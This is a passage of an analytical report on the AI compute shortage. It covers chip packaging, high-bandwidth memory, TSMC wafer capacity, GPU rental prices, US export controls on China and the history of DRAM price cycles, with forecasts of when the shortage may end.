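If 18 times as many researchers produce the same growth rate, each contributes an eighteenth as much. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reports that an earlier version of the study found productivity in the semiconductor industry falling by about 6.8% a year. At that rate, an eighteenfold fall takes a little over 40 years, about the time from the early 1970s to the mid-2010s.

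In this model, if an industry stopped adding researchers, its growth rate would halve about every ten years. Density that had been doubling every two years would, after a decade, double only every four. Anyone who forecasts by extending the old trend is therefore assuming that companies will keep adding researchers at about 7% a year.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* disputes that ideas have become "harder" to find. Chip density had doubled about 25 times since the early 1970s, making chips more than 30 million times as dense. The next doubling would therefore add over 30 million times as many transistors per unit of area as the first did, so it is no surprise that it would take many more researchers. Measured by transistors added, each researcher has become far more productive. This is a fair criticism of the word "harder", but buyers of computing have come to expect steady percentage gains,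 and those gains have still taken ever more people.

Firms kept up the effort partly because they expected one another to. In the 1990s the sociologist Donald MacKenzie described Moore's law as a self-fulfilling prophecy. Chip designers planned products for densities that did not yet exist, and toolmakers developed the machines to reach those densities because they expected customers to need them on schedule. A manufacturer that fell behind risked losing customers to rivals that kept up. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* likewise calls the law a benchmark that became a rule for the industry.

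The US semiconductor industry made the expectation explicit in its first national roadmap, drawn up in 1992, and an international version followed later in the decade. The roadmaps listed the features that chips should have in each coming year and marked the requirements that no known manufacturing method could yet meet. Hundreds of companies could then work towards the same dates. The last edition of the international roadmap came out in 2016.

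The trend was steady partly because of coordination. A forecaster who extends it to power lines or gas turbines assumes that industries with different customers and regulators will invest on a similar schedule.

### Why engineers concentrate on the slowest part

The roadmaps marked the kind of problem that the historian Thomas Hughes called a "reverse salient" in *Networks of Power* (1983), a history of electrification. A reverse salient is a part of a growing system that lags behind the others, and engineers and investors concentrate on it. Hughes borrowed the term from military history, where it means a stretch of an advancing front that has fallen back.

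Thomas Edison's direct-current power stations are Hughes's best-known example. They could supply only customers within a mile or so, because carrying low-voltage current any further took too much copper. Engineers solved this by developing a different system, alternating current, which transformers can raise to a high voltage for the journey and lower again at the other end. Chip designers did something similar after 2004, when they turned to parallel chips instead of solving the clock-speed problem.

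Hughes's idea explains why the argument from history has often worked. A bottleneck attracts money and talent because it holds everything else back. According to TeamDay, Andreessen calls Nvidia's profits a "bat signal" to the rest of the chip industry and expects cheaper chips from AMD, the large cloud companies and Chinese manufacturers.

However, attention to a bottleneck does not guarantee a solution, or a quick one. People in telecommunications knew around 2000 that the last stretch to the home was the problem, but most households worldwide still had no fibre available to them in 2014. Solving one problem also tends to expose another. Parallel chips sped up arithmetic so much that memory now limits many of them. The repeated ending of bottlenecks therefore supports the view that there is always another scarcity as well as the view that scarcity always passes.

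### The cases people forget

Lists of past technology booms mostly contain successes, because technologies that stayed scarce and expensive rarely had booms. Electricity, personal computers and cloud computing are on IP Carrier's list partly because they became abundant. To test the claim that scarcity always ends, a researcher would have to list bottlenecks before knowing whether they ended.

Madrona also sets no deadline for its claim that scarcity "eventually" broke every time, so an ongoing shortage can't contradict it.

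The statistical studies have a milder form of the same problem. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten years of data, which would exclude technologies that failed early. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. That was reasonable for forecasting technologies that were already improving, but it means their results can't be used to estimate how likely a new technology's cost is to fall in the first place.

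The 13 excluded technologies include crude oil, petrol, gas-turbine power and nuclear electricity. Computer hardware, by contrast, had some of the fastest price falls in the collection. AI data centres need both chips and power, so an average over all technologies is of little use for predicting their costs.

Oil, the first precedent on Madrona's list, is an awkward one. Farmer and Lafond report that, after inflation, coal cost about as much in 2013 as in 1890, and that much the same is true of oil and gas. Refining may well have become cheaper, as Madrona says, and the world certainly produced far more oil, but a resource can become abundant without a lasting fall in its price.

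Nuclear power is a clearer counterexample. Its cost per kilowatt-hour in the United States roughly doubled or tripled over the decades that Farmer and Lafond chart, even though engineers gained experience from many plants. Solar modules appeared at about the same time, and their price per watt fell about 2,330-fold between 1956 and 2013, after adjusting for inflation. Experts did not foresee this difference, and for several decades their forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by roughly a factor of three.

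Airliner speeds reached a limit. The Douglas DC-3 of 1936 cruised at about 330 kilometres an hour, and the first successful jets of the late 1950s at about 900. If that trend had continued, airliners would now fly at nearly 20,000 kilometres an hour, but long-haul jets still cruise at about 900. Air resistance rises steeply close to the speed of sound. Concorde flew at more than twice that speed from 1976 to 2003, but it burned several times as much fuel per passenger, and many countries banned supersonic flight over land.

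Air travel kept growing even though flights didn't get faster, because airlines made seats cheaper. Computing got around the limit on clock speed in a similar way. But cheaper seats didn't help passengers who needed to cross the Atlantic in an hour.

### Why a cost curve cannot date the end of a shortage

The studies by Nagy and colleagues and by Farmer and Lafond forecast the cost of one unit, but they don't measure whether buyers could get as many units as they wanted.

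Cost and price can also diverge for years, as when a memory maker's production cost falls while customers bid up the price of its chips. Occasional price rises are normal even during a steep long-term decline. Given the average trend and yearly shocks that Farmer and Lafond measured for DRAM, its price should rise in about one year in eight. The rise in memory prices in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that the long decline is over, though the decline is equally weak evidence that prices will fall next year.

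In *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (2011), Martin Hilbert and Priscila López added up the capacity of the world's devices between 1986 and 2007. General-purpose computing capacity grew 58% a year, two-way telecommunications 28% and storage 23%, equivalent to doubling every 1.5, 2.8 and 3.3 years. Supply can therefore grow very fast for two decades, but these totals also do not show how much more people would have bought. Buyers often want more capacity when it becomes cheaper, so demand can stay ahead of supply.

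Construction times matter more than cost curves over the next few years. The large orders that persuaded suppliers to expand came only around the end of 2025, according to Wallstreetcn, and a chip factory or packaging line takes 24 to 36 months to build and approve. Bajarin and Goldberg agree that most of the new capacity will arrive in 2028. Bajarin expects demand to exceed supply by 5 to 10% even then, while Goldberg expects a glut and a price war. They disagree because they expect different levels of demand, and an experience curve does not predict demand.

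Market opinion has been no steadier. It changed direction twice in twelve months, which no experience curve did. In late 2025, investors feared that technology companies were building too much. By spring 2026, Semafor was reporting that companies were short of compute because they had underestimated demand or failed to secure supplies. In late November, The Information's *AI Stocks’ Big Worry* reported that investors were worried about a glut of chips.

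## What limits the supply of AI computing today?

Packaging was the scarcest input to AI chips in late 2024, and memory became the scarcest in 2025. In 2026 the factories that make processor dies also reached full capacity, and rental prices for graphics chips rose, even for models several years old. US export controls create a further shortage in China that new factories elsewhere would not end.

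### From silicon wafer to AI chip

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design AI chips but do not make them. They send the designs to TSMC, which builds the circuits on silicon wafers and cuts the wafers into logic dies. TSMC makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

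High-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. They stack DRAM dies and ship the stacks to TSMC, which places them beside the processor die on an interposer, a thin slice of silicon with very dense wiring. Nearly every major AI chip uses this process, which TSMC calls CoWoS, because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between processor and memory.

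Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the logic die about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages it about 8 weeks before shipping. Extra chips therefore take around four months to ship after they are ordered, even if every factory has room for the order.

New suppliers rarely appear. A leading-edge logic factory costs tens of billions of dollars, and its engineers work close to the scale of single atoms, using know-how that rivals have struggled to match. CNAS counts over 20 significant memory producers in the 1990s, but repeated gluts bankrupted one after another until three large ones remained.

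### Packaging first, then memory

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that the four designers used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging output in late 2024 and early 2025, so packaging limited AI chip production. TSMC increased its CoWoS capacity about fivefold in two years, from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. An interposer carries mostly wiring, which is much coarser than the transistors on a logic die, so a packaging line does not need the most advanced lithography machines.

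By late 2025 the four designers' share of CoWoS had dropped to 80–85%, which left some room for others. Packaging can still hold back a single company. Analysts cut their forecast for Google's 2026 output from four million chips to three million, reportedly because Google could not get enough CoWoS capacity. Google's supply still grew. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which helps design and supplies Google's chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the previous quarter. The total computing power of those shipments doubled because the newer chips were more powerful.

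Memory became the bottleneck in 2025, partly because its buyers changed. In December 2024 alone, Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), worth about $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers. New US export controls then stopped those sales. The four American designers were also putting much more memory into each chip. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, compared with 141 in the older H200. In the second half of 2025, the four took nearly all of the world's HBM supply.

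The designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and high-bandwidth memory accounted for about $20 billion of the $30 billion increase. Memory now makes up around two-thirds of an AI chip's component cost, up from half at the start of 2024. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected the memory bottleneck to last through 2027 because memory makers had cut investment in 2023 and 2024 and new factories take years to build.

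| Component | Main suppliers | Share used by the four designers in 2025 | Speed of expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge logic wafers | TSMC (about 90%) | 11–12% | Two to four years for a new factory |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Over 90%, nearly all in the second half | Several years for a new factory |
| Advanced packaging (CoWoS) | TSMC | Over 90%, falling to 80–85% | Capacity grew about fivefold in two years |

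These shares are estimates. TSMC does not disclose its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI estimates it for the months between analysts' year-end figures, and it takes the size of the HBM market from Micron's statements. The gap between about 90% and about 11% is far too large to result from estimation errors, but small changes from one quarter to the next could be noise.

### Why 11% of the logic was a softer limit

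Phones, personal computers and networking equipment use most leading-edge logic. For the four designers to get twice as many logic wafers in 2025, other buyers would have had to give up about one wafer in eight. AI companies earn enough per chip to outbid a phone maker for those wafers. But the designers already took 90% of the HBM supply, so outbidding every other buyer would have increased the amount they got by at most a ninth. Any further increase would have had to wait for new factories.

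If AI companies' demand for logic wafers doubled every year while total output stayed the same, their share would rise from 11% to 88% in three years, so they could keep growing by outbidding other buyers for three years at most. They have less room than this suggests, because the 11% covers several generations of manufacturing process. The newest AI chips, including Nvidia's Vera Rubin and Google's TPUv7, all need TSMC's 3 nm process, so the companies that design them compete directly with one another for capacity.

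TSMC reserves capacity for customers with a long record of steady orders, such as Apple, even when others would pay more. It reportedly turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for extra capacity. Epoch AI's description of logic as a softer constraint fits 2024 and 2025, the years its data cover, better than 2026.

### TSMC's factories and ASML's machines

Epoch AI estimates that factories worldwide produced 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers on 3 to 5 nm processes in the year to August 2025, or about 280,000 a month. TSMC was using only around 70% of its 3 nm capacity in early 2025. Since late that year, it has used close to or above 100%, partly by postponing maintenance, according to CNAS.

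TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said in November 2025 that demand was about three times what the company could produce. That figure probably overstates what customers would use. During the chip shortage that followed the COVID-19 pandemic, buyers ordered the same chips twice to be sure of getting some, and manufacturers who built for those orders ended up with idle factories. Wei has admitted being "very nervous" about whether AI demand is real.

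By spring 2026 TSMC had sold its 2 nm capacity through 2028. A new factory takes two to four years to build, mainly because of its clean rooms, where one speck of dust can ruin a chip. TSMC's first Arizona factory already makes 4 nm chips and the company plans five more there, but customers had booked all of the fourth factory's capacity before construction began. In April 2026 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that supply would not meet demand until 2027.

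These factories also depend on a single supplier, the Dutch company ASML. It is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest layers of a chip, projecting patterns smaller than a virus onto the wafer. Each machine weighs about 165 tons, and ASML sold 44 in 2024. Logic and memory makers both need them, so TSMC and SK Hynix would compete for the same machines if they expanded at once. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's EUV machines.

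There is little sign that ASML's output is a bottleneck yet, though it could become the next one. CNAS collected 16 public statements about scarce compute from executives between October 2025 and April 2026, and none mentions lithography. The executives disagree about what is scarce. On 24 March 2026 a Broadcom executive blamed TSMC's capacity, while OpenAI's chief operating officer named memory and said power had been the problem before. Both may have been right about their own companies, because what a company lacks depends on what it has already contracted for.

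### What it costs to rent a chip

Computing equipment normally loses value fast. Performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, according to Epoch AI, so after four years a dollar of new hardware does three times as much. An H100, which Nvidia released in 2022, should therefore rent for about a third of its original rate in 2026 to stay competitive. Leading chips also stop being used for the most demanding work, with a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it.

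The H100 has been an exception to this pattern. In May 2026 CNAS reported, using indices from the research firms Silicon Data and SemiAnalysis, that an H100 cost more to rent than it had several years earlier. Meta decided to keep some older data centres running longer than planned because it could not buy new servers fast enough.

Newer chips became more expensive too. Between early September and early December 2026, the trading firm Ornn's index for Nvidia's B200 rose 40% and SemiAnalysis's rose 20%, according to Сизов's *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (2026). The table also includes figures from two articles on the news site EconoTimes. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares the prices of completed rentals with advertised prices, and *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives "implied" rents for four chips.

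| Chip | Measure | Date in 2026 | Dollars per hour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Completed rentals | 16 October | 2.74 | EconoTimes |
| H100 | Median advertised price | 12–18 October | 3.53 | EconoTimes |
| H100 | Implied rent | 28 November | 2.95 | EconoTimes |
| H200 | Implied rent | 28 November | 6.88 | EconoTimes |
| B200 | Silicon Data index | January to 16 March | 4.40 to 5.04 | CNAS |
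| B200 | SemiAnalysis index | September to December | 5.52 to 6.62 | Сизов |
| B200 | Ornn index | September to December | 6.38 to 8.92 | Сизов |
| B200 | Implied rent | 28 November | 9.52 | EconoTimes |
| B300 | Implied rent | 28 November | 10.85 | EconoTimes |

The highest B200 figure from around the start of December is 44% above the lowest. The measures cover different sellers and probably different contract lengths, so the direction of each series is more informative than its level. Advertised prices are also higher than what customers pay. The two October figures for the H100 differ by 29%, although they come from different samples and can't be compared exactly.

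The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 and differs mainly in its memory, with 141 gigabytes instead of 80. On 28 November it rented for more than twice as much as the H100. If the rental price data are reliable, customers are paying chiefly for memory, which fits the memory bottleneck in the component data. However, the H200 price had jumped almost 15% in a week, so the exact ratio means little.

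The largest AI companies pay much less than these hourly prices. In March 2026, Dwarkesh Podcast put the cost of renting a gigawatt of computing for OpenAI or Anthropic at $10 to $13 billion a year. A modern AI chip draws about 1,000 watts, and the rest of the site uses roughly another 1,000 watts per chip, so a gigawatt runs about 500,000 chips. That works out to $2.30 to $3.00 per chip per hour, at a time when Silicon Data's B200 index stood at $5.04. Hourly prices reflect what customers without long contracts will pay for the last available chips, and those customers feel a shortage first.

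*標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品* (吳, 2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 the financial data company S&P Global began publishing a more standard measure, a set of 16 daily prices for Nvidia chips. The prices cover four chip models, with separate prices for rentals that the provider may interrupt, and are quoted both per hour and per million tokens (the fragments of text that AI models produce).

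### Signs of a surplus

Some recent reports suggest instead that AI computing is becoming less scarce. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply. In *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, from the same outlet, brokers suggested that some AI developers had rented more servers than they needed. At the end of November, Parekh wrote that Anthropic was returning chips and that SpaceX had cut its rent for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the family that includes the B200 and B300, from $15.50 an hour to about $11.

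SpaceX's price cut is weak evidence of a glut, because even the new price is above every figure in the table. The unsold servers are stronger evidence. Sellers may leave servers idle for a while before they accept a lower rent, in which case a glut would show up late in the indices.

The companies that compile the indices saw little change by early December. According to a TechCrunch report relayed by Сизов, Ornn's head of markets said that hourly rents dipped once, after the November rule on remote use of advanced chips. The head of one cloud company estimated that the rule might return about a gigawatt of computing to the market, which is a lot but not enough to cause an extreme glut.

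Token prices have fallen for customers of AI services, which Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, attributes to cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Use has surged, but spending has slowed sharply, most of all among the heaviest users. AI companies are paying more for chips while charging less for the tokens those chips produce. They can do that only while investors cover the difference or each chip produces many more tokens, so today's high chip rents may not last into next year.

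### Scarcity by law in China

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI derived these shares from customs records in October 2026. US export controls have broadly covered advanced AI chips since October 2022. The United States and its allies also restrict the parts and machines China would need to make its own advanced chips, including high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and EUV lithography machines.

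The effect is visible at Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images, company statements and estimates of the site's cooling to estimate that it has a capacity of 81,000 H100-equivalents and cost $6.4 billion. In November Epoch AI calculated that this was 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre. It is 5% of the newer figure for Colossus 2, which is 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The Horinger site is projected to reach 141,000 by early 2028, which would still be less than a tenth of Colossus 2's current capacity.

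Huawei is shorter of memory than of factory capacity for logic dies. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, would have capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, while a large increase in production of Huawei's Ascend AI chips would need at most 20,000. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Huawei in 2026, and Epoch AI expects the gap to narrow to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese memory makers expand.

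By then the quality of each chip will matter more. Without EUV machines, Chinese factories are limited to 5 to 7 nm class processes, while Nvidia moves on to finer ones. Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from almost 3 times in 2026 to 9 times in 2028. Multiplying the two gaps gives Nvidia about 200 times Huawei's output in 2026 and about 100 times in 2028. Huawei plans to get around the problem by stacking logic circuits vertically, but the first Ascend chip built that way is not due until 2030.

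Smuggling eases China's shortage but doesn't end it. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips provide 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of all the compute in China. Because the November rule also restricts renting chips abroad, the Chinese developer Z.AI may have to delay the release of a model from that month to 2027, according to EconoTimes.

Lifting the export controls would help China quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce in any one year until at least 2028. Chinese developers would probably want the H200s because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

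Those three million chips would, however, compete with chips for American customers, because the H200 uses the same scarce TSMC wafers, HBM and packaging. When uncertainty over the rules stalled H200 sales in March 2026, Nvidia switched the H200's TSMC capacity to Vera Rubin chips, for which it had firm American orders. US rules require exporters to certify that sales to China take nothing away from the American market, and CNAS doubts that any company can honestly do so while these chips draw on the same supply.

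CNAS and CFR want to keep the export controls. Their opponents argue that limited sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on American hardware and slow China's own chip industry. CNAS replies that the Chinese government is already spending billions on domestic chips, regardless of what Washington allows companies to sell. While chips are scarce worldwide, the controls mostly determine who gets them. If supply met demand elsewhere, China would still be short of chips until the law changed or its own factories caught up in memory and lithography.

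## Will investment end the shortage, as it ended earlier ones?

Earlier shortages of memory chips ended within about three years, as new factories opened or demand fell, and prices then crashed. Memory makers are investing heavily again, and the first large new factories should open in late 2027 and 2028. Forecasters expect the shortage to end sometime between 2027 and 2030. They disagree about how much memory AI companies will want by then, and about whether three cautious manufacturers will overbuild as manufacturers did when there were more of them.

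### The memory cycle in numbers

A new memory factory costs $15 to $20 billion and usually takes several years to start production, according to *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The owner has spent most of that money before the first chip ships, so it pays to run the factory at full capacity even when prices are low. Buyers can't adjust quickly either, because a phone or server doesn't work without memory. A small mismatch between supply and demand therefore causes a large change in price.

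The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose the price of a chip is

price = $10 × (demand / capacity)³

where demand is the number of chips that buyers would take at $10. Factories open two years after makers start building them. Each year, makers start enough new capacity to cover that year's shortfall.

| Year | Demand at $10 | Capacity | Price | New capacity started |
|---|---|---|---|---|
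| 1 | 100 | 100 | $10.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 125 | 100 | $19.53 | 25 |
| 3 | 125 | 100 | $19.53 | 25 |
| 4 | 125 | 125 | $10.00 | 0 |
| 5 | 125 | 150 | $5.79 | 0 |
| 6 | 138 | 150 | $7.70 | 0 |
| 7 | 151 | 150 | $10.25 | 1 |
| 8 | 166 | 150 | $13.65 | 16 |

Demand jumps by a quarter in year 2 and the price almost doubles. Makers start building 25 units of capacity, but none of it has opened by year 3 and the price is still as high, so they start another 25. The factories started in year 2 are enough to end the shortage in year 4. When the factories started in year 3 open too, the price falls to $5.79 and makers start no new ones. Demand then grows by 10% a year, and by year 8 there is a new shortage.

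Real managers know what is under construction and should do better than this. But no company controls what its rivals build, and one that builds less may lose sales to the others. Makers also can't legally agree to build less. Samsung, Hynix and other companies pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing DRAM prices between 1999 and 2002, and paid over $700 million in fines.

### The shortage of 1988

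Trade policy made the 1988 shortage worse. In 1985, after heavy investment, DRAM prices collapsed and most American makers, including Intel, left the business. The United States accused Japanese companies of selling below cost. Under an agreement of September 1986, the US Commerce Department calculated minimum prices for each Japanese exporter based on that company's costs. Japan's trade ministry pressed Japanese companies to cut production in 1987, just before demand for personal computers picked up.

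John McCallum, whose disk prices appear above, also collected advertised memory prices. In his data, a megabyte cost about $130 in late 1987, about $500 in the second half of 1988 and about $100 in early 1990. The economist Kenneth Flamm concluded in *Mismanaged Trade?* (1996) that government-guided restraint in Japan contributed to the shortage. The restraint was probably not the only cause, because makers were also switching to a new generation of chips with four times the capacity, and such switches are always slow at first.

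Apple bought large stocks of memory at 1988 prices and raised the price of its Macintosh computers that September. Within months memory became cheaper, and Apple was left with expensive chips and falling profits. In June 1989 seven American companies, including IBM and Intel, announced a joint DRAM maker called US Memories. But the shortage was already ending, other computer makers declined to invest, and the founders dropped the plan in January 1990. The high prices did attract a lasting new supplier, but it was South Korean. Samsung had lost money on DRAM for years, then made a profit in 1988 and kept expanding.

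### One chip through three cycles

DRAMeXchange, TrendForce's price service, has tracked the contract price of an 8-gigabit DDR4 chip since June 2016. PC makers used DDR4 widely until DDR5 replaced it. Large device makers negotiate contract prices with memory makers. Eastmoney's *10月DRAM价格再创新高！机构：四季度涨价态势延续* (2026) gives the oldest and newest prices in the table.

| Month | Price of the chip | Stage of the cycle |
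|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | $2.90 | Before the boom |
| September 2018 | $8.19 | Peak |
| July 2019 | $2.94 | After the crash |
| September 2021 | $4.10 | Peak during the pandemic |
| September 2023 | $1.30 | Bottom of the glut |
| March 2025 | $1.35 | Before the present shortage |
| October 2026 | $27.50 | Latest price |

The boom of 2016 to 2018 came from phones with more memory and from the first large wave of cloud data centres. The price nearly tripled over 27 months. It then fell 64% in ten months as new capacity came into use and cloud companies, which had stocked up, stopped ordering.

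The glut of 2023 followed a rush to buy computers during the pandemic. When sales fell in 2022, chips piled up. Memory chip inventories reached 31 weeks of supply in the first quarter of 2023, according to TechInsights' chip-analysis newsletter, *The Chip Insider®*. Samsung's chip division lost about 15 trillion won (roughly $11 billion) that year. The three large memory makers cut production and investment, and inventories returned to normal in 2024.

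The present rise is much larger than the earlier ones. The price of this DDR4 chip has gone up 20-fold since March 2025, while the boom that ended in 2018 nearly tripled it. DDR4 prices exaggerate the shortage, because makers were already phasing DDR4 out. But the price of the newer 16-gigabit DDR5 chip also rose more than fivefold, from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 eleven months later, according to Team Group figures reported by Herbst.

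### How the shortage of 2025 began

Memory makers entered the shortage with too few factories because of their cuts in 2023 and 2024. AI companies then wanted far more high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which uses about three times as much wafer area per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM, according to a Micron executive cited in *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October* (Rojas, 2026). If a maker moves 20 of every 100 wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM, its ordinary output falls by 20%, and the HBM replaces only a third of the lost gigabytes. Its total output in gigabytes falls by 13%, although it processes as many wafers as before.

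AI data centres also need ordinary DRAM for their servers. CSIS expects data centres of all kinds to take about 70% of the world's memory output in 2026. OpenAI reportedly made agreements in 2025 for up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month, roughly 40% of world output.

Output has barely grown since. In the third quarter of 2026, DRAM revenue was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments rose only about 4%, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives surge*. The average price per unit of memory therefore rose about 4.5-fold (4.69 ÷ 1.04). Part of that increase comes from a shift towards more expensive products, but most of it must come from higher prices for the same products.

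The makers therefore have plenty of money to invest. They took in over $192 billion from DRAM in the third quarter, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). In all of 2024, sales of all types of memory, including flash, totaled $165 billion. One quarter's DRAM revenue would pay for about ten factories, but those factories couldn't open by next year.

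### Opening dates and forecasts

CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* forecasts no relief from SK Hynix's new plants in the United States and South Korea before late 2027. The company's largest project, at Yongin in South Korea, could add DRAM supply from 2028, according to Wang's *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (2026). Micron's new factories should open in 2027 and 2028, according to Supply Chain Connect's *AI Boom Drives a Memory Shortage*. Chinese makers are also expanding, and a November report summarised in EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) forecasts that most of their planned capacity will be available within two years.

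A factory starts production on its opening date but can take a year or more to reach full output. That may explain part of the gap between these opening dates and the latest forecasts in the table, which include those reported in *Sigmaintell* (Chiang, 2026), *RAM Prices in 2027* (Pritchard, 2026), *Samsung* (Chen, 2026) and *SK Hynix predicts memory crunch will peak in 2027* (TechSpot, 2026).

| Forecaster | Forecast | Sells memory? | Source |
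|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmaintell, a Beijing consultancy | Gap narrows significantly in 2027, possible downturn in 2029 | No | Chiang |
| Counterpoint | Prices stabilise around the middle of 2027 | No | EconoTimes |
| TrendForce | Contract prices level off in late 2027 and fall in 2028 | No | Pritchard |
| Team Group | Balance in the second half of 2028 at the earliest | Yes | Herbst |
| Samsung | Worse in 2027 than in 2026, lasting through 2028 | Yes | Chen |
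| SK Hynix | Peak in 2027, lasting through 2030 | Yes | TechSpot |
| Deloitte, a consultancy | No meaningful new capacity until 2029 or 2030 | No | Rojas |

Companies that sell memory mostly expect a longer shortage than the research firms do. They know their own building schedules best, but they also benefit from predicting a long shortage, because a customer who expects memory to be scarce until 2030 is more likely to sign a long contract at today's prices. Deloitte's forecast is the hardest to reconcile with the others, since Micron and SK Hynix both plan to add capacity by 2028. Deloitte may be using a stricter definition of meaningful added capacity.

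The construction dates fit the middle of this range best. Prices could stop rising in 2027, when buyers see new supply approaching, but output can't grow much before 2028.

### Prices in November and December 2026

The price of ordinary DRAM is still rising, but more slowly. The 16-gigabit DDR5 chip reached about $52 in October, its tenth monthly record in a row, according to Eastmoney's *DRAM连续10个月刷新最高价* (2026). That was 4% more than in September, whereas in the first quarter of the year TrendForce had expected contract prices to rise by 90 to 95% in three months. Edaily's *낸드값 23개월 만에 꺾였다…D램 상승폭도 둔화* (2026) reports that the price of DRAM for PCs set another record in November, although weak PC sales limited the increase.

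Long contracts are also slowing the rise in memory prices. Many of them cap the price (심, *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…4분기 가격 상승폭 둔화 전망*, 2026). Some Chinese companies have postponed purchases because they find memory too expensive (Edaily, *D램값 10개월 연속 사상 최고…中업체들 "너무 비싸" 구매 보류*, 2026).

By mid-November, sellers were already cutting spot prices for memory, which buyers without contracts pay for immediate delivery. They wanted to clear their stocks, while buyers waited for prices to fall further, according to 서 (2026), in *D램·낸드 현물가격 약세…값 내려도 구매자 '관망'*. Two weeks earlier, Team Group's chief executive, Gerry Chen, had said spot prices were 30 to 50% above contract prices, so they would have to fall by 23 to 33% to reach the contract price. A fall that large would end the premium that desperate buyers pay, but it would not necessarily mean that memory was plentiful.

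TrendForce expects average DRAM prices to rise by 10–15% in the fourth quarter, then by 5–10%, 3–8%, 0–5% and 0–5% in the four quarters of 2027. Compounded, the 2027 increases would leave prices 8–31% higher at the end of 2027 than at the end of 2026. An analyst quoted by Edaily in November expected Samsung and SK Hynix to charge 40% more on average in 2027 than in 2026. Both forecasts can be right, because prices were lower in the early months of 2026. The 2027 average would therefore be well above the 2026 average even if prices stopped rising at the end of 2026.

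### The case for another turn of the cycle

Willy Shih of Harvard Business School, quoted by Herbst, says memory booms have always ended once new factories opened. If SK Hynix, Micron and the Chinese makers carry out their plans, several new factories will open at about the same time, much as in the worked example.

Some of today's demand may also not be real, because buyers may again be ordering more than they need, as they did in the chip shortage after the pandemic. Suppose makers can deliver 100 million chips and customers need 110 million. If every customer orders 50% more than it needs, makers receive orders for 165 million. The shortfall appears to be 65 million chips when it is really 10 million. Once capacity reaches 110 million, customers can get what they need, and they cancel their orders for the other 55 million.

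Nobody knows how large this effect is in 2026. *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, mentions reports of hoarding by small traders and major manufacturers in Shenzhen, Tokyo and California. Some sellers on the spot market also had stocks to clear in November. OpenAI may buy less than its agreements allow, since they cover "up to" 900,000 wafers a month. If it took half that amount, a fifth of the world's DRAM output would be available to other buyers.

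High prices are reducing real demand as well. The research firm IDC expects smartphone shipments to fall by 16.7% in 2026, and Apple has reportedly cut component orders for its latest phones. This helps AI companies only a little. If every buyer outside data centres cut purchases by 16.7%, that would free about 5% of the world's output, enough to raise the supply to data centres by 7%.

The largest risk to prices is that a few companies will change their spending plans. CSIS projects that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet will raise their yearly spending on AI data centres from $217 billion in 2024 to about $650 billion in 2026. Memory makers are building factories for continued growth, such as the further 50% rise in cloud companies' capital spending that TrendForce forecasts for 2027. If spending merely stayed level in 2028, there would be no demand for the new factories' output when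 they opened.

### The case for a longer shortage

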